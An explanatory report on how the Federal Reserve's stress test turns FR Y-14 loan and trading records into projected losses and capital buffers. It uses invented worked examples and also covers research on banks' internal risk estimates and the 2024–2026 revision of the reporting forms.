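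The 2025 model grouped borrowers by percentiles of the vendor's default probabilities and then matched those percentiles to ratings. Using rating classes from the start removes that step. Broad classes also help at the two ends of the scale, where data are scarce. If only a handful of top-rated companies have defaulted, an estimate for that grade alone would be unreliable. But the Fed gives every borrower in a class the same default probability, even if some are noticeably safer than others.

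The Federal Reserve chose the BBB spread because it gave the most consistent results across different versions of the model. In the pandemic data, unemployment and GDP sometimes appeared to affect defaults in the wrong direction. With the spread, the model needs no special pandemic term like the one for credit cards, but its projected losses depend heavily on that single variable. If the Fed wrote a scenario with very high unemployment but calm bond markets, the corporate model would produce fairly small losses, so the Fed has to choose a spread that fits the rest of its scenario.

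The formula for EAD adds part of the unused credit line to the amount already borrowed:

EAD = drawn balance + k × (committed balance − drawn balance)

The factor *k*, which the Fed calls the loan equivalent factor, is the share of the unused amount that the Fed expects the borrower to draw before defaulting. Companies in trouble often draw on their credit lines while they still can, so a lender may be owed much more at default than a year earlier.

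Consider an invented loan with a $50 million commitment, of which the borrower has drawn $30 million. With *k* at 50%, the borrower draws half of the remaining $20 million, so EAD is $40 million. If PD is 4% and LGD is 40%, the expected loss is:

4% × 40% × $40 million = $0.64 million

If the bank reports a drawn balance of $40 million instead of $30 million and everything else stays the same, only $10 million is unused. Half of that is $5 million, so EAD is $45 million and the expected loss rises to $0.72 million. The extra $10 million of debt adds only $5 million to EAD because the Fed had already assumed that the borrower would draw half of it.

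The rating, which is the bank's own estimate, has a larger effect. If a lower rating doubled PD to 8% while the drawn balance stayed at $30 million, the expected loss would double to $1.28 million.

If the 4% is the chance of default in the first quarter, the loan has a 96% chance of reaching the second quarter without defaulting. If PD then rose to 6%, with EAD and LGD unchanged, the expected loss in the second quarter would be 96% × 6% × 40% × $40 million, or about $0.92 million. Repeating this calculation for later quarters produces a series of quarterly losses from one record.

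Loans whose balance exceeds the commitment need a different rule for EAD. Suppose a borrower owes $52 million on a $50 million commitment, perhaps because of unpaid fees. With *k* at 50%, the formula would give $51 million, less than the borrower already owes. The Federal Reserve proposed to use the outstanding balance as EAD whenever that balance equals or exceeds the commitment, so EAD for this loan would be $52 million.

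Another proposed change affects standby letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay a third party if its customer does not. The 2025 model assumed that customers would use all of the unused amount. If the invented $50 million facility were a letter of credit, its EAD would be $50 million and its expected loss $0.80 million. The Fed proposed lowering *k* to 50%, which it found closer to the data. This would reduce the facility's expected loss to $0.64 million. The Fed expected the change to have little effect on total corporate losses. When a bank does not report the committed balance, the Fed has to make a separate assumption.

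### Trading positions

Loan losses build up over months as borrowers stop paying, but trading losses can occur in a day because banks record trading positions at market prices. The Fed therefore adds a global market shock to the recession scenario for banks with large trading operations. The Federal Reserve's *2026 Final GMS Model* defines the shock as a set of hypothetical changes in many prices and rates, including share indices, currencies, commodities, interest rates and credit securities. The Fed counts the resulting losses in the first quarter of the projection.

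Schedule F of the FR Y-14Q gives the sensitivity of a bank's positions to each of these prices and rates. At its simplest, the calculation multiplies each sensitivity by the matching shock and adds the results:

Change in value ≈ Σₖ sensitivityₖ × shockₖ

The next table applies it to an invented trading book.

| Price or rate | Reported sensitivity | Shock | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | Loses $2 million per 0.01-point rise | Fall of 1 point | +$200 million |
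| BBB spread | Loses $1.5 million per 0.01-point rise | Rise of 3 points | −$450 million |
| Share prices | Gains $4 million per 1% rise | Fall of 40% | −$160 million |
| Euro against the dollar | Gains $3 million per 1% rise | Fall of 10% | −$30 million |
| Total | | | −$440 million |

The gain on interest rates reduces the total loss from $640 million to $440 million. This offset depends on the Fed's choice of shocks. If interest rates had risen by a percentage point instead, as they can when investors fear inflation, the bank would have lost $200 million on them, for a total loss of $840 million.

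For options and similar positions, the Fed needs the profit-and-loss grids, and a shock may fall between two entries. Suppose a bank reports a $12 million loss if share prices fall 10% and a $70 million loss if they fall 20%. Averaging the two losses gives an estimate of $41 million for a 15% fall. If losses accelerate as prices fall, the true figure is lower, perhaps $35 million. More closely spaced entries would reduce this error, but the bank would have to value its positions at more price levels.

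In addition to price changes, banks face the risk that a bond issuer will default suddenly, which can cause a much bigger loss than a wider spread would. The Federal Reserve's *Market Risk Models* (2025) therefore covers a Trading Issuer Default Loss Model as well as the Trading Profit and Loss Model. Other models use the counterparty data in Schedule L to estimate losses on derivatives, including the loss if a bank's largest counterparty defaults.

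The Fed publishes the shocks as spreadsheets on its *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Tests 2026* page. A bank could use them to check a calculation like the one in the table, but an outsider could not because the sensitivities are confidential.

### From losses to the capital ratio

The Fed combines the expected losses on individual loans into a loss rate for each portfolio. If a bank has $10 billion of corporate loans and expected losses on them of $90 million in a quarter, the loss rate for that quarter is 0.9%. The Federal Reserve's *Aggregation Models* explains how these rates are combined with the rest of a bank's finances. The Fed generally assumes that a bank keeps its total assets, including loans and securities, at their current level and its risk-weighted assets roughly constant. A bank therefore cannot improve its result by planning to stop lending in a recession, which might protect the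 bank but would make the recession worse.

Expected losses reduce capital before the borrowers default. Banks hold an allowance, which is a reserve for future loan losses, and must add to it when they expect more losses. In the stress test, the Fed sets this allowance equal to the losses it projects for the next four quarters. The cost to the bank in each quarter, called the provision, is:

Provision(t) = loss(t) + allowance(t) − allowance(t−1)

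Suppose the Fed projects that a bank will lose $0.5 billion, $1 billion, $1.5 billion, $1.5 billion and $1 billion on its loans in the first five quarters of the projection. At the end of the first quarter, the bank needs an allowance of $5 billion, the total for the following four. If it began with $3 billion, it must add $2 billion and also cover the $0.5 billion it lost that quarter. Its provision is therefore $2.5 billion, even though it has lost only $0.5 billion so far.

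The timing is harder to model when the Fed projects charge-offs instead of defaults, because banks often write off a loan well after the borrower stops paying. Credit card defaults exceeded charge-offs early in the 2007–2009 crisis and fell below them later. For portfolios whose charge-offs it projects with a regression, the Fed proposed to multiply the allowance by 1.15, the highest ratio of defaults to charge-offs it found in the crisis, using four-quarter averages. If it projected $200 million of charge-offs over the next year, the allowance would be $230 million.

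The Fed then subtracts provisions and any trading losses from the bank's revenue after other expenses. It projects revenue with separate models that mostly use FR Y-9C and FR Y-14Q data, according to its *Descriptions of Supervisory Models*. Suppose the invented bank starts with $24 billion of common equity tier 1 (CET1) capital and $200 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 12%. In the first quarter, it earns $1 billion before provisions, has no trading losses, and makes a provision of $2.5 billion. Ignoring taxes and dividends, its capital falls to $22.5 billion and its ratio to 11.25%.

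The Fed repeats this for nine quarters and finds the lowest ratio. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) gives the calculation for the stress capital buffer:

Buffer = starting CET1 ratio − lowest projected CET1 ratio + planned dividends

Planned dividends are four quarters of common stock dividends, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. If the invented bank's ratio fell from 12% to 9.3% and its planned dividends were 0.5%, its buffer would be 3.2%, or $6.4 billion.

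A single record has almost no effect on a bank's total loss estimate. Raising the drawn balance on the $50 million corporate loan increased its expected loss by $80,000. The same change on 1,000 such loans would add $80 million to the bank's expected losses, or 0.04% of its risk-weighted assets. Since capital requirements depend on the total, a small error that a bank repeats across a portfolio matters much more than a large error on one loan.

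### Why a common model makes banks comparable

When each bank uses its own model, a high loss estimate may mean riskier loans or a more pessimistic model. If the Fed applies the same equations and scenario to every bank, the results can differ only because of the data the banks report.

Turning loan records into loss estimates also requires banks to use the same definition for each field. The credit card schedule, for example, has three fields for how late a payment is: the number of days past due, the number of billing cycles missed as of the end of the cycle, and the number missed as of the end of the month. A customer who pays between the end of the cycle and the end of the month may be delinquent in the second field but up to date in the third.

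Different parts of the 2025 credit card model used different fields to measure how late an account was. The Federal Reserve proposed using the number of billing cycles past due at the end of the cycle throughout, or the month-end number if that was missing. An account would be treated as 30 to 119 days late at two, three or four cycles past due, and as in default at five or more. The proposed rule is no more accurate for any particular customer, but the Fed would apply it to every bank in the same way.

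Small differences in a field can also have too large an effect on the loss estimate. The 2025 card model put credit scores, limits and some other variables into bands. If one band ended at 679, a customer with a score of 679 could get a much higher PD than one with 680, while customers at the top and bottom of a band got the same PD. The proposed model uses continuous lines whose slope changes at certain points, so similar accounts get similar losses.

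In the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve stopped treating governments rated AA− or higher as counterparties that could default. It takes these ratings from the banks. If banks rate the same government differently, it uses the median rating for all of them.

### What a common model misses

A single model for all banks gives the same loss estimate to loans with the same records, even if the loans differ in risk. Suppose two banks lend to small manufacturers with the same ratings and debts. One bank visits its borrowers and stops lending when it notices trouble, and 3% of its loans default in a recession. The other rarely checks on its borrowers, and 5% of its loans default. If the Fed estimates a single relationship from both banks' records, it may assign each bank a 4% default rate. It would then require too much capital from the first bank and too little from the second.

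Estimating a separate model for each bank would not necessarily solve this. A bank might have only a few dozen corporate defaults in its history, so a lucky decade could be mistaken for skill. The Fed pools the industry's records, which produces a more reliable average but loses some real differences between banks. A common model can also give banks an incentive to make loans that look safer in the reported fields than they are. A bank that relaxed its checks on borrowers' accounts to compete for business could lend more without immediately raising its projected loss rate.

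The Fed deliberately leaves out some differences between loans. In some U.S. states, a lender must go to court to foreclose on a house, which takes longer and usually costs more. The 2025 mortgage model projected higher losses in those states. The Fed proposed applying the same average to every loan instead, partly because states change their laws and some are difficult to classify. If 40% of loans were in states that require a court process, the Fed would treat each loan as if it had a 40% chance of being in one. It also proposed dropping an adjustment that raised LGD for business loans in foreign countries where troubled loans take longer to resolve.

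The argument for these changes is weaker than that for a national house price path, because a lender usually knows whether it will have to go to court to foreclose, while nobody knows which region the next recession will hit hardest. The Federal Reserve notes that academic research supports the distinction between states. The proposed treatment would make the model simpler and less sensitive to doubtful classifications, but it would understate losses for some banks and overstate them for others.

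A bank's contracts can also reduce its projected loss, for example when a retailer shares the losses on a credit card. The Federal Reserve already adjusted for agreements that shared both revenue and losses, and for the 2026 test it extended the adjustment to more types of agreement, including those that share profits. It can allow for such differences and still use a common model, provided that it collects the relevant terms and applies the same adjustment to every bank that has them.

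A common model can also use assumptions that are wrong for every bank. Banks record some loans at their market value, and the Fed projects losses on these with a separate model. In 2025 that model assumed that borrowers would draw all of their unused credit before defaulting and that lenders would lose 75% of the debt. After Morgan Stanley asked for a review of its capital buffer, the Fed agreed to recalculate it. The Fed lowered the assumed share of unused credit drawn to 65% and the assumed loss to 50%, which it found closer to past experience, and used the new figures for all banks in the 2026 test.

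If the invented $50 million corporate loan were one of these, the old assumptions would give an EAD of $50 million and a loss in default of $37.5 million. The new ones give $43 million and $21.5 million. The projected loss in default falls by 43% although nothing in the bank's record has changed. To find the problem with the old assumptions, the Fed had to compare them with actual defaults and drawdowns. Comparing banks with one another would not have revealed it, because the Fed had used the same assumptions for all of them.

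## What loan-level detail adds and where the Fed still relies on banks' estimates

Suppose two banks have each made two mortgages on houses worth 100. Bank A lent 60 on each house, while Bank B lent 40 on one and 80 on the other. Both banks have lent 120 against houses worth 200, with an average loan-to-value ratio of 60%. House prices then fall 30%, and selling a house costs 10% of the price, so a lender that sells a house after a default recovers 63. Bank A loses nothing on a default, because it is owed only 60, but Bank B loses 17 if the borrower who owes 80 defaults.

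A model based on totals would compare debts of 120 with sale proceeds of 126 and project no loss for either bank. It also would not show that one of Bank B's borrowers now owes 80 on a house worth 70 and so has less reason to keep paying.

The loss on a defaulted loan with balance *b* is:

Loss = max(0, b − 63)

The loss on a defaulted loan is zero for any balance up to 63 and then rises one for one with the balance. So if both loans default, the average loss is 8.5 for loans of 40 and 80 but zero for two loans of 60.

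How much this detail matters depends on how far prices fall. If prices fell only 10%, a sale would bring in 81 and neither bank would lose anything. If they fell 60%, a sale would bring in 36, and each bank would lose 48 if all its borrowers defaulted. In this example, the individual balances affect the estimated loss only when prices fall by between about 11% and 56%. The 30% fall in the 2026 scenario is well inside that range.

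### Does more detail always predict better?

A regulator that has loan records can group them before modeling instead of modeling each loan separately, and grouping sometimes produces better forecasts.

Hale, Krainer and McCarthy (2019), in *Aggregation Level in Stress Testing Models*, tested this on home equity lines of credit. They used a commercial database from CoreLogic, a property data company, rather than the FR Y-14. The data covered 454,724 credit lines between 2002 and 2013. They counted a default once the borrower was 90 days past due.

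They built models at several levels of detail. The simplest predicted a single national default rate. Others predicted a rate for each county, or for ten groups of loans sorted by credit score, loan-to-value ratio or debt-to-income ratio. The most detailed predicted default for each loan. At each level, they tried many combinations of variables and kept the 18 to 25 that performed reasonably well. They then estimated these models on data ending in each of 12 successive months in 2008 and 2009, forecast the next nine quarters, and compared the forecasts with what happened.

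| Level of the model | Average squared error, all models kept | Average squared error, best model | Underprediction measure, all models kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | 0.033 | 0.006 | 0.97 |
| Credit score groups | 0.042 | 0.007 | 1.02 |
| Loan-to-value groups | 0.042 | 0.020 | 1.11 |
| Debt-to-income groups | 0.036 | 0.022 | 1.07 |
| County | 0.016 | 0.008 | 1.05 |
| Individual loan | 0.085 | 0.057 | 1.32 |

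In the last column, a figure above 1 means the models predicted too few defaults. The county models had the smallest errors on average. The best national model was slightly more accurate than the best county model, but small changes in the choice of variables could make the national models much worse. A modeller who must choose before the recession would therefore take less risk with a county model. All the loan-level models predicted too few defaults, which is a serious fault in a stress test.

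Hale and colleagues attribute this mainly to measurement error. Borrowers who lose their jobs are more likely to default, but loan records do not show job losses, so the model uses the county's unemployment rate for every borrower there. Homeowners with credit lines may also differ from the county's other residents. As a result, the loan-level models gave too little weight to unemployment and house prices. Many of the differences between individuals cancel out in county averages.

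National averages have a different weakness because the mix of loans can change. Hale and colleagues cite the stress models that a federal regulator used for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored mortgage companies. Those models made large errors when lenders began making different kinds of loans before the financial crisis.

The case against loan-level models is weaker than it appears from the table. In a separate comparison using data up to June 2008, the study applied the same variables at every level. With the variables that worked best nationally, the squared error was 0.007 for individual loans and 0.005 for counties. With the variables chosen for the loan-level model, the error rose to 0.065 for individual loans but stayed at 0.005 for counties. Much of the loan-level models' poor performance therefore came from combining individual records with a long list of loan characteristics.

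The study also could not test the effect in the two-bank example. Its data did not consistently include the borrower's first mortgage, so the models could not identify when a borrower's total debt on a house exceeded its value. It also measured errors in predicting the default rate of one large portfolio, not the differences between banks. A county model could predict that rate well and still make the same prediction for Bank A and Bank B if both lend in the same county.

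Li and Zhang made a similar comparison for residential mortgages in *The impact of data aggregation and risk attributes on stress testing models*. They too found that loan-level models did not always perform best, but that information on the loans' risk attributes significantly improved the models.

These results support testing several levels of aggregation, which a regulator can do only if it has loan-level records. With them, it can group loans by county and later regroup them by credit score, but it can't break a reported total back down into loans. Hale and colleagues needed the individual records even to build their county models.

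Individual records also let a regulator find connections between loans that industry totals for corporate lending would not reveal. From December 31, 2026, banks must report whether a financial sponsor, such as a private equity firm, owns at least 25% of a corporate borrower, and must name the sponsor. If one firm controlled ten companies that borrowed from six banks, the Fed could add up all the loans that might be at risk if the firm got into trouble.

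### Facts and estimates in the same record

Even a very detailed record can depend heavily on the bank's opinion, because the same row often combines facts that someone can check against a contract or ledger with estimates from the bank's own model or judgement.

| Item | Kind | Evidence that could show it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committed balance | Fact | The loan agreement |
| Payment status | Fact | The bank's payment ledger |
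| Breach of a financial condition of the loan | Mostly fact | The loan agreement and the borrower's accounts |
| Current value of specialised machinery | Estimate | An independent appraisal, which is also an estimate |
| Internal rating | Estimate | Defaults on many similar loans over several years |
| Sensitivity of a trading book to interest rates | Estimate | A revaluation of the trades with another model |

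An error in a bank's estimate may take years to detect, whereas a factual error can be corrected by checking one document. Suppose a bank reports a 2% annual probability of default (PD) for 100 similar borrowers when the true figure is 3%. If defaults are independent, there is a 42% chance that no more than two borrowers will default in a year, which would make the bank's estimate look accurate or even cautious. In reality, defaults tend to cluster in recessions, so a few good years are even weaker evidence that the estimate is right.

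The Federal Reserve's May 2026 notice replaces an estimate with a fact that contains similar information by collecting whether a borrower has breached a financial covenant. Covenants are conditions the borrower must meet, such as keeping debt below a certain multiple of earnings. A breach gives the lender contractual rights much as a missed payment does, but breaches are more common and happen well before a payment default, so the Fed sees them as an early warning. It had proposed to collect breaches of all covenants, but limited the new field to financial ones after a commenter pointed out that nonfinancial covenants were ambiguous.

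The same notice extends the reporting of borrowers' accounts to borrowers that are nondepository financial institutions, meaning financial companies that do not take deposits, such as private credit funds. The Fed will be able to compare a bank's rating of a fund with figures for the fund's debts and assets. The change does not cover special purpose entities, which companies set up to hold particular assets or carry out particular transactions. Banks may also leave some fields blank, although the Fed says it will follow up if they omit pertinent data. For some of these borrowers, the bank's rating will therefore remain one of the main indications of risk.

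### When banks rate the same borrower

Large companies often take out syndicated loans, which several banks share. Each bank makes its own estimate of the borrower's probability of default (PD), so researchers can compare banks' estimates for the same borrower at the same time. Firestone and Rezende found in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (2013) that PD estimates from nine large US banks differed substantially, but only a few banks' estimates were systematically higher or lower than the others.

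If a bank is too optimistic about some borrowers and too pessimistic about others, the errors partly cancel out across its portfolio. Consistent optimism is more worrying, especially if low estimates save the bank money. Under Basel II, a set of international capital rules published in 2004, some large banks can use their own estimates of borrowers' probability of default (PD) to calculate risk-weighted assets. A bank that lowers its PDs can report a higher capital ratio without raising capital.

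In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) looked for signs of this among 15 banks that used or were preparing to use these rules. They used data from the Shared National Credit Program, a federal collection on large syndicated loans that is separate from the FR Y-14. The data covered 14,870 loans over 14 quarters between 2010 and 2013. For each loan, Plosser and Santos compared each bank's PD with the median for the banks that reported one.

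One bank's PDs were on average 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower PDs. A Tier 1 capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with PDs about 0.07 percentage points lower, on loans with a median PD of 0.7%. Such differences can have a large effect on capital. By the study's calculation, reducing an average loan's PD from 1.5% to 0.8% lowers its risk weight from 90% to 75%, which would remove $15 million of risk-weighted assets on a $100 million loan.

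Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time and found that its PDs tended to be lower when its capital ratio was lower. This makes it less likely that the pattern arises because banks with little capital are less cautious by nature and has nothing to do with regulation. The relationship was stronger for large loans, risky loans and loans to private companies, about which there is less public information to contradict the bank. The PDs of banks with less capital were also worse at explaining the interest rates those banks charged, which suggests that the banks knew more about the risks than their PDs showed.

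These results come from a small group of banks. They measure bias relative to other banks, not to actual defaults, so they would not show whether every bank in a syndicate was too optimistic. For the American banks alone, the relationship was statistically significant with one measure of capital but not with another. The study also found no link between capital and banks' estimates of loss given default (LGD).

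In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used loan records from Germany's central bank to compare actual defaults with PDs, which are banks' estimates of the chance that a borrower will default within a year. When Germany adopted Basel II in 2007, large banks moved their loans to the new rules one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. A company might therefore have had loans from two banks that both estimated its PD, only one of which used the estimate to set capital for the loan.

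For the same company in the same year, banks' estimated probabilities of default (PDs) were 22% to 29% lower where they determined capital. If one bank reported a PD of 0.38% that did not affect its required capital, a bank whose capital depended on its PD would typically have reported about 0.27% to 0.30%. Using actual default rates instead of reported PDs would have raised required capital on the affected loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%, according to the study. Banks also charged higher interest rates on these loans, which suggests that they knew the loans were risky.

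PDs on existing loans did not change significantly when the loans moved to the new rules, so the banks do not seem to have simply rewritten their estimates. But in 2009, PDs on loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults by 0.8 percentage points more than PDs on loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

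On whether estimates were too low, the German evidence is stronger than the American evidence because it includes defaults. But it covers only one country up to 2012, and the researchers had to infer interest rates from companies' accounts. Loans also did not move to the new rules in random order, although comparing the same company across banks removes many of the possible distortions.

Unlike these two studies, *Banking on Disagreement* (Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, 2026) used FR Y-14 data. It took PDs for syndicated loans from the corporate schedule of the FR Y-14Q and measured the gap between the highest and lowest PD that banks reported for the same borrower. The median gap was 0.51 percentage points, about 90% of the median PD.

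Much of this disagreement appears to come from differences between the banks' models. A borrower's profitability, debt and size explained an average of 54% of the variation in a bank's PDs, but banks weighted these characteristics very differently. Among transport companies, the weight on profitability varied by a factor of about four. These differences persisted. Banks that had lent to a borrower for longer also tended to report lower PDs, perhaps because they knew things about the company that its accounts did not show.

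Banks can also mean different things by a PD. Some estimate an average over good and bad years, while others estimate the risk under current conditions. In a boom, a long-run estimate might be 2% and a current one 1%, even if the two banks agree about the company. Jin and colleagues found that these different definitions did not explain the link between disagreement and loan terms. Borrowers paid higher interest rates when banks disagreed more, so the reported PDs seem to reflect at least some of what lenders believed.

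The study did not find that banks under more pressure to conserve capital reported systematically different PDs, though it could not rule out the bias that earlier research had found. There is therefore stronger evidence that American banks disagree about risk than that they understate it in the FR Y-14 to save capital. Even honest disagreement is a problem for the stress test, because two banks with equal shares of the same loan could get different projected losses.

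### Where banks' estimates enter the stress test

For its corporate loan model, the Fed converts banks' internal ratings to a common scale. This removes differences in labels but does not correct ratings that are too favorable. If an optimistic rating reduced a borrower's probability of default by a quarter, the expected loss would also be a quarter too low. Under the broad rating classes proposed in October 2025, small rating differences would have no effect within a class but would matter more when they moved a borrower into another class.

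The Fed could use the median rating for syndicated loans, as it already does for governments, but many smaller companies borrow from only one large bank. And if all the banks are too optimistic, the median will be too.

Projected trading losses depend more directly on the bank's estimates, because the bank calculates the sensitivities. Suppose a bank reports that it loses $1.5 million for each 0.01-percentage-point rise in the BBB spread, but the true figure is $1.8 million. If the spread rises three percentage points, the Fed would project a loss of $450 million instead of $540 million. A single wrong entry could therefore understate losses by $90 million, while a wrong entry for one mortgage would have little effect on the total.

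Counterparty losses involve more layers of estimation. The credit valuation adjustment (CVA) depends on the chance that a trading partner will default and on how much it might owe then. A CVA sensitivity is an estimate of how much the adjustment changes when a market price or rate moves. Banks that make different assumptions can report different sensitivities for identical contracts.

One such assumption is the margin period of risk, the time from a failing counterparty's last payment of collateral until the bank has closed out or replaced its trades. If price changes are independent from day to day, their typical size grows with the square root of time, so a bank that assumes ten days would allow for price moves about 1.4 times as large as one that assumes five.

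From December 31, 2026, the Federal Reserve will require all banks to assume ten days when they report CVA sensitivities. It also meant to adopt a second standard assumption, but its May 2026 notice is inconsistent about which one. The explanation supports "no credit downgrade triggers", which means a bank can't count on contract terms that take effect if the counterparty's credit rating falls, such as a right to demand more collateral. The sentence announcing the decision instead refers to "no gains from netting".

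The netting and downgrade assumptions are very different. If a counterparty owes a bank $80 million on one trade and the bank owes it $50 million on another, netting reduces the bank's exposure from $80 million to $30 million. The mention of netting is probably a drafting error, since the Fed had just acknowledged that this assumption was ambiguous and said the schedule already used the downgrade assumption elsewhere. Either assumption would make the banks' figures more comparable, but the banks would still calculate them.

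Banks will also have to list their 25 largest counterparties under a recession scenario that they design themselves. The Fed could learn about risks its own scenario misses, because a bank may know best which events would hurt it most. But the Fed would be relying on the bank for both the scenario and the estimated result.

The Fed could also replace some of its own revenue projections with those that banks already submit. A bank's noninterest income, such as fees for managing investments or advising on mergers, can depend on lines of business that an industry model describes poorly. Using the bank's forecast might improve accuracy, but it would bring back the reliance on banks' own estimates that the Fed built its models to avoid.

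Suppose a bank normally earns $2 billion of fees a quarter, or $18 billion over the nine quarters of the test. If the Fed's model projects a 20% fall and the bank projects a 5% fall, the bank's forecast is $2.7 billion higher. If the bank has $300 billion of risk-weighted assets, the difference is 0.9% of those assets before tax. A bank could gain as much from an optimistic revenue forecast as from understating the risk of thousands of loans.

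### Degrees of independence

A regulator can run its own model and still depend on the bank for the numbers that matter most. Its independence therefore has several parts, and it may have some without the others:

- Own model: the regulator chooses the equations and runs them, so the bank cannot change how a given record becomes a loss.
- Own data checks: the regulator can compare the bank's entries with evidence that the bank cannot easily alter, such as a signed contract, a market price or another lender's report.
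- Own inputs: the regulator gets the most important inputs from other sources or calculates them from reported facts, instead of accepting the bank's estimates.

The Fed's position differs across the parts of the stress test:

| Part of the test | Own model | Own data checks | Own inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities | Yes | Strong, because public codes identify each holding | Often available from market sources |
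| Mortgages | Yes | Strong for balances, dates and payment status | Mostly reported facts, plus the Fed's scenario |
| Corporate loans | Yes | Strong for balances, weaker for ratings | Partly, because the bank supplies the rating |
| Trading | Partly, because the bank's pricing models produce the sensitivities | Limited without a list of trades | The shocks, but not the sensitivities |
| Counterparties | Partly, because the bank calculates the exposures after the shock | Limited, though several banks may report the same counterparty | The shocks, but few of the exposure figures |

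By this definition, the Fed is much more independent when it projects mortgage losses than when it projects trading losses.

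## What the reporting costs and how its scope is negotiated

The Fed could rely less on banks' estimates if it collected a list of every trade or more complete accounts for every borrower, but banks would have to spend more staff time on reporting. US law requires the Fed to estimate that time and invite public comment before it changes the reports. Banks use these comments to argue about individual fields.

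### How the Fed counts the hours

The Paperwork Reduction Act generally applies when a federal agency asks ten or more people or companies the same questions. The agency must estimate the burden, which is the time, effort and money respondents spend on generating, keeping and providing the information. This includes reading the instructions, setting up computer systems, searching records and checking the report. The burden generally excludes work a company would do anyway. A bank must know what each mortgage borrower owes whether or not the Fed asks, so the burden of reporting that balance comes mostly from extracting the figure, putting it in the Fed's format and checking it.

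Most federal agencies need approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, to collect information. OMB delegated that authority to the Fed's Board in 1984 for the Board's own collections, according to the Federal Reserve's May 2026 notice. The Fed therefore both estimates the burden of the FR Y-14 and decides whether the data justify it.

The basic calculation for each part of the reports is:

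Burden = number of companies × reports per year × average hours per report

One more hour of work on each report adds a total of 140 hours a year for the quarterly form, which 35 companies file, and 396 hours for the monthly form, which 33 companies file.

In May 2026, the Federal Reserve estimated that all three forms take a total of 774,828 hours a year, an increase of 12,989 hours, or 1.7%. The total averages about 22,100 hours for each of the 35 companies, equivalent to 11 full-time employees working 2,000 hours a year. The increase averages about 370 hours per company, or roughly nine weeks of one person's time. Hours vary widely between companies, since a global bank with a big trading business completes many schedules that a regional lender can skip.

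A total in hours also counts a clerk's time the same as a risk modeler's. At an assumed $100 an hour, the reports would cost the industry about $77 million a year, or $2.2 million per company. Software and outside vendors would add to that, as would the Fed's own spending on processing and checking the data.

A bank may have much more money at stake in its capital requirement than in the cost of reporting. For a bank with $300 billion of risk-weighted assets, a change of 0.1 percentage points in the stress capital buffer changes the capital it must hold by $300 million. If equity costs the bank five percentage points a year more than debt, holding that much extra capital costs $15 million a year, several times the assumed average cost of filing the reports. A bank may therefore care more about how the Fed will use a new field than about how long it takes to fill in.

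The 2026 total is hard to compare with estimates from 2011, when the Fed designed the forms for 19 companies and had not yet added the monthly one. Even if each form takes no longer to complete, the total could have grown because more companies file and there are more forms.

### From a new risk to a new field

The Fed's latest completed revision started with a concern about bank lending to nondepository financial institutions, such as private credit funds. If these borrowers suffer losses in a recession, the banks that lend to them may too. The Fed already received records of such loans in the corporate schedule, H.1, but it did not require the borrowers' financial accounts. In June 2024, it proposed collecting those accounts, along with better data on counterparties and many smaller changes to the reporting.

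| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 21, 2024 | The Fed publishes its proposal |
| August 20, 2024 | The comment period ends |
| September 30, 2024 | Proposed start date for the new quarterly and monthly data |
| May 20, 2026 | The Fed publishes the final version |
| December 31, 2026 | Actual start date for most of the new data |

The new data will therefore start nine quarters later than the Fed proposed.

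The original timetable was probably unrealistic. It left 41 days between the end of the comment period and the first reporting date for the Fed to settle the final instructions and for banks to change their systems. Commenters wanted more time to build and test those systems, and one said that four quarters from the final notice would be enough for most changes. The Fed gave banks a little over seven months. It argued that it needed timely data to address emerging risks, and that it had already dropped or eased several changes that commenters found burdensome. A few minor changes, and some that reduce the burden, took effect sooner.

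Most of the delay came from the 21 months between the end of the comment period and the final notice. If the Fed had published its decision at the end of 2024 and given banks the full four quarters, the data would have started on December 31, 2025, a year earlier than they will.

Even then, the Fed may not be able to use the data in its next stress test. In October 2025 it proposed moving the test's starting date from December 31 to September 30, to allow time for public comment on the scenarios. A test based on banks' positions on September 30, 2026 would be one quarter too early to include the new fields.

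Estimating a model from these reports will take even longer. The first reports can show how much debt a private credit fund has, but not how often funds with that much debt default in a recession. To estimate that default rate, the Fed needs several years of records that include a downturn, or comparable data from another source.

### Bargaining over individual fields

The Federal Reserve received six comment letters on the 2024 proposal. Three came from financial industry groups, one from a bank and two from organizations associated with small business investment companies, which are government-licensed funds that invest in small businesses. Fed staff later met with banks, industry groups and a law firm to discuss the letters.

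Commenters objected that lenders to nondepository financial institutions do not always use or collect figures from these borrowers' accounts. One wanted banks to report a borrower's short-term and long-term debt only if they already collected those figures regularly, because the figures might reveal sensitive information about the borrower's activities. That commenter also suggested minimum amounts below which banks would not have to report certain items.

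The Fed kept the fields and declined to set minimum amounts. It pointed out that banks may already leave a field blank when the information is unavailable or does not apply, and that the reports are confidential. It agreed to exempt special purpose entities and fronting facilities after commenters argued that data on these borrowers would be burdensome to provide and of little use to supervisors. In a fronting facility, one bank pays out on behalf of a group of lenders and relies on the others to reimburse it.

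Letting banks leave fields blank keeps the cost down, but it could leave the largest gaps where banks know least about their borrowers. If one bank asks a fund to report its short-term debt and another does not, the Fed will have better data on the more careful bank's loan.

**Type of financial borrower.** Banks also have to report what kind of institution each nondepository financial borrower is. Several commenters asked the Fed to use the categories proposed for the Call Report, the financial return that individual banks file, so that banks could sort the loans once for both reports. The Fed added the five matching categories from the FR Y-9C to an existing field, but kept a separate field with more detailed types because it considered five categories too few for stress testing. It expanded the instructions to make the detailed types easier to apply.

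**Private equity sponsors.** The Fed's first proposal for the financial sponsor fields had no ownership threshold. Commenters called the definition too broad and asked for either a minimum ownership share or a test of legal control. The Fed chose a 25% minimum, which matches the Shared National Credit report. It also clarified that the fields apply to all corporate borrowers and that banks should name only the largest sponsor if there are several.

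The narrower version is easier to report consistently, but it leaves out some connections. If one firm owns 40% of a borrower and another owns 35%, only the first will appear in the data. The Fed would underestimate how many loans depend on the second firm.

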